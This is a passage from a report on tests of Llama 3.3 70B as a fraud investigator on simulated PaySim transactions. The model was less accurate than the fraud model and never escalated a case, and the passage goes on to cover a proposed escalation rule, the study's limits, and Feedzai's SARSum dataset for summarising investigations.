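Sharma tested whether such an investigator would improve on the fraud model's decisions. Sharma took 30 fraudulent and 30 honest transactions with middling fraud scores from PaySim, a simulation of mobile payments. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, could look up each transaction's details, its fraud score and the five largest SHAP attributions for that score, the network of accounts around it, and how closely it resembled known fraudulent and honest transactions. The language model had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", and give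 its reasons.

| Who decides | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud model, with a cut-off at 0.5 | 43 of 60 | 71.7% |
| Language model | 39 of 60 | 65.0% |

The language model overruled the fraud model eight times, which corrected two mistakes and introduced six. With so few disagreements, a split of six to two could easily be chance. In all eight cases, the fraud model had rated fraud more likely, and the language model cleared the transaction because it resembled the closest known honest transaction more than the closest known fraud. In one fraudulent transaction, 411,566.70 went to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The fraud score was 0.677, but the language model cleared it. An analyst who is shown similar past cases could make the same mistake, especially if fraudsters try to make their transactions look ordinary.

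The language model wrote a coherent justification even when it was wrong, and it never escalated a case. Sharma therefore proposed a separate rule that sends a case to a person if the language model contradicts a fraud score of at least 0.65 or at most 0.35. The rule would have escalated two of the 60 cases, and the language model was wrong on both. But Sharma devised the rule after seeing these cases, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

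Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and current language models are far more capable, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what a bank could achieve today. The automated benchmark also compared two programs without having analysts read the reports, so it did not measure the reports' added effect on analysts' decisions. Sharma recognises that finding out whether the evidence is useful to reviewers would take a study with fraud analysts or other intended users.

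The month-long trial of the system for finding money mules involved working analysts, but it tested the written explanations together with a new detector, so it can't show what the explanations added.

Analysts also have to write up cases, because banks must report suspected money laundering to the authorities. Feedzai has published a dataset, SARSum, for developing programs that summarise investigations for these reports. A good summary could save an analyst time even if it never changed a decision, provided that checking it took less time than writing one by hand.
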